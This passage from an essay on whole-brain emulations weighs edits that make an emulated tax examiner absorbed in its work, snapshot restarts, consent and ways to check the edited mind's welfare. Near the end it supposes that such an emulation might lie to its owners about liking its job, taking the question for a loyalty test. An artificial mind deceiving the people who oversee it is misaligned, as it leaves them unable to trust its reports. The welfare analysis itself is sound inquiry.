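The choice among these counts depends on what a copy loses when it ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, through such things as memory and intention, rather than identity. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person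 dies. But as Shulman notes, the question concerns a copy who continues from where the person left off. The examiner has no such successor at five o'clock, because tomorrow's copy will continue from the morning after the holiday.

Another of Parfit's cases, the Branch Line, is closer. A person is about to die, while a copy made shortly before will live on. Moore and Gottlieb summarise the lesson in their lecture notes on Parfit, *Never forget where you came from*, as that the copy is not me, but I have just as much reason for special concern about its future. If that is right, the examiner loses little more than the shift itself when it ends. That loss would be small after a dull day and larger after a day on which it discovered something, so each copy would lose more the better the edit worked.

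Shulman mentions a more relaxed view, on which deleting a copy and restarting from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who forgets the night still has the brain that went through it, while a restarted copy shares only a past with the deleted one. Each copy resumes from the saved state, so if the operator had saved the examiner halfway through a sentence, every copy would begin by finishing that sentence.

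The examiner's own opinion may not settle the matter either. Competition would favour emulations that accepted being ended, whether because they thought it was not death or because they were willing to die, as the soldier in Shulman's example is for her country. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) had already predicted that evolution would produce uploads (emulations) who valued life even when it was hard or short. An examiner would therefore probably be calm at five o'clock whether or not ending harms it.

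Hanson puts more weight on consent. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he points out that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. But the examiner would agree once, on its best morning in months, and 1,000 copies would remember agreeing. Its consent would mean more if it had first worked a full, typical shift and remembered it.

Retiring the copies would avoid ending them, and Hanson calls it very cheap because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. If the examiner works at 1,000 times human speed, a retired copy living at human speed costs about a thousandth as much. But after 1,000 shifts, the 1,000 retirees would together cost about as much as a second working examiner. An owner with thin profits would be tempted to slow them down further or delete them.

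Hanson's reply also gives owners a selfish reason not to rely entirely on restarts. Copies that adapt to different tasks may learn different things and may be hard to merge into one mind. If the owner keeps only brief copies of a single original, innovation could suffer badly. So a tax office might keep at least one examiner running for years to learn the new rules, and that examiner would need another source of flow.

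### The five designs compared

| Design | Challenge | Variety | Choice | Accurate belief | How it could fail | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task tuning | Real | Real | Of methods, not tasks | Kept | Hard returns run out | Careless work and complaints |
| Appraisal edit | Only apparent | None added | None added | Lost where edited | Results contradict it, or worry replaces interest | Needless checking, or what looks like diligence |
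| State clamp | None added | None added | Weaker if it can't give up | Kept, but interest is no guide to the work | Holds a mere sign of flow | Perfect readings and rigid behaviour |
| Trait edit | Real, if the job has room | Real, if the job has room | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Boredom, or contentment in bad conditions | Side projects, or nothing |
| Snapshot restart | Fixed at the saved level | Feels new but repeats | Made once, before copying | Kept only if someone tells it | Each shift goes wrong in the same way | The same mistakes and complaints every day |

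### The employer's shortcut

The examiner's owner sells checked returns. To check them well, the examiner may need to be absorbed in the work, but it may not need to enjoy it, and an edit that supplied only absorption might be cheaper.

An employer could easily miss the difference. In Melnikoff and colleagues' third experiment, people enjoyed the mixed game more than the one that punished every miss, but they responded no faster and no more consistently, probably because they were already responding almost as fast as people can. An employer who measured only performance would have had no reason to choose the game people enjoyed more.

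The examiner could become joyless without anyone intending it. Shulman describes how an owner might improve a workforce by giving thousands or millions of copies different training or software changes, testing their performance and using the best to build the next generation. Because the procedure doesn't measure enjoyment, it would gradually remove any that used a few resources and added nothing to the work. Competition would make this worse. Shulman argues that near subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage lets one line of emulations outbid another for hardware. An owner who spent an extra 2% on keeping examiners happy might therefore lose the business to one who did not.

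Hanson is more hopeful. According to his chapter summaries, the emulations' world does well by utilitarian standards because productive people are happier. But that link holds in unedited people, and an edit could break it. His better argument is that brains are too complex for engineers to do more than tweak. He therefore thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting. If so, engineers would struggle to build an examiner with no capacity for enjoyment, but they might still be able to build one that enjoyed its work only faintly.

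### Checking an edited mind

Someone who cared about the examiner's welfare would need evidence other than its output. Such evidence is hard to get even with people. *Designing for Deep Engagement* (2023), an MIT thesis, presents four ways to promote deep engagement, but it became mostly a study of method because it was so hard to tell whether one of them meaningfully affected flow.

The obvious way to check how the work felt is to switch the edit off, wait for any relief at stopping to pass, and ask the examiner. But an appraisal edit could distort the examiner's memories, so that trivial returns still seemed momentous in hindsight, and switching off a trait edit would change the temperament of the examiner who answers. With snapshot restart, only a copy that had finished its shift could report on the shift, and the owner would have to keep that copy running.

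The examiner might also have reasons to lie. Hanson expects emulations to suspect that any unusual experience is a simulation designed to test their loyalty, and a question about whether they like their job might well seem like such a test. If owners chose the kind of uncomplaining workaholic that Caplan describes in his Econlib review, the answers would be even less reliable.

Privacy would reduce the lying. Hanson imagines putting copies in a "safe" that lets out only one bit of information. A copy could work an edited shift inside one, then answer yes or no when asked if it would willingly do so again. Repeating this with 1,000 copies from the same file would add less than it seems to, because they would share the same loyalties and blind spots.

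Choices may reveal more than ratings, as they did in the second tile-game experiment. The examiner could try edited and unedited shifts and then choose between them, with the same pay for both. It should choose while unedited and after a break, because people can badly want a state they do not much enjoy, as gamblers do. A trait edit would still interfere with this test, because it changes the examiner making the choice. The same copy would have to try both shifts without being restarted, since restarting would erase its memory of the first.

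An exit provides another check. The owner could put a button in the examiner's virtual office that ended the shift without penalty, and count how often the examiner pressed it. But an absorbed examiner may never think about the button, and a clamped one might be unable to lose interest, so an unpressed button proves nothing by itself. An inspector could test the exit by making the job plainly pointless for an hour, such as by sending the same return over and over. If the examiner kept checking it, the exit would not be working, even if the contract included a right to leave. Switching the edit off during pauses would give the examiner a fairer chance to use the button, and a decent retirement would give it somewhere to go.

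An unedited copy of the examiner, given the same returns, could serve as a control to show how the edit had changed accuracy, confidence and willingness to carry on. The owner could bias the comparison by giving both copies work so dull that almost any edit would seem to help. A fairer test would add an unedited copy with better work and another with more time off. These controls would be minds too, and the one with the dull job might be bored for months for the sake of the experiment.

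One kind of edit could defeat all these checks. It would make the examiner want the work without enjoying it, and keep that desire active when everything else was switched off. The examiner would then praise the job, choose it again and ignore the exit, and comparison with the unedited controls would only make it look more contented. An inspector would have to examine the edit itself to find out which parts of the mind it had changed, and an owner could easily refuse on the grounds that the design was a trade secret.
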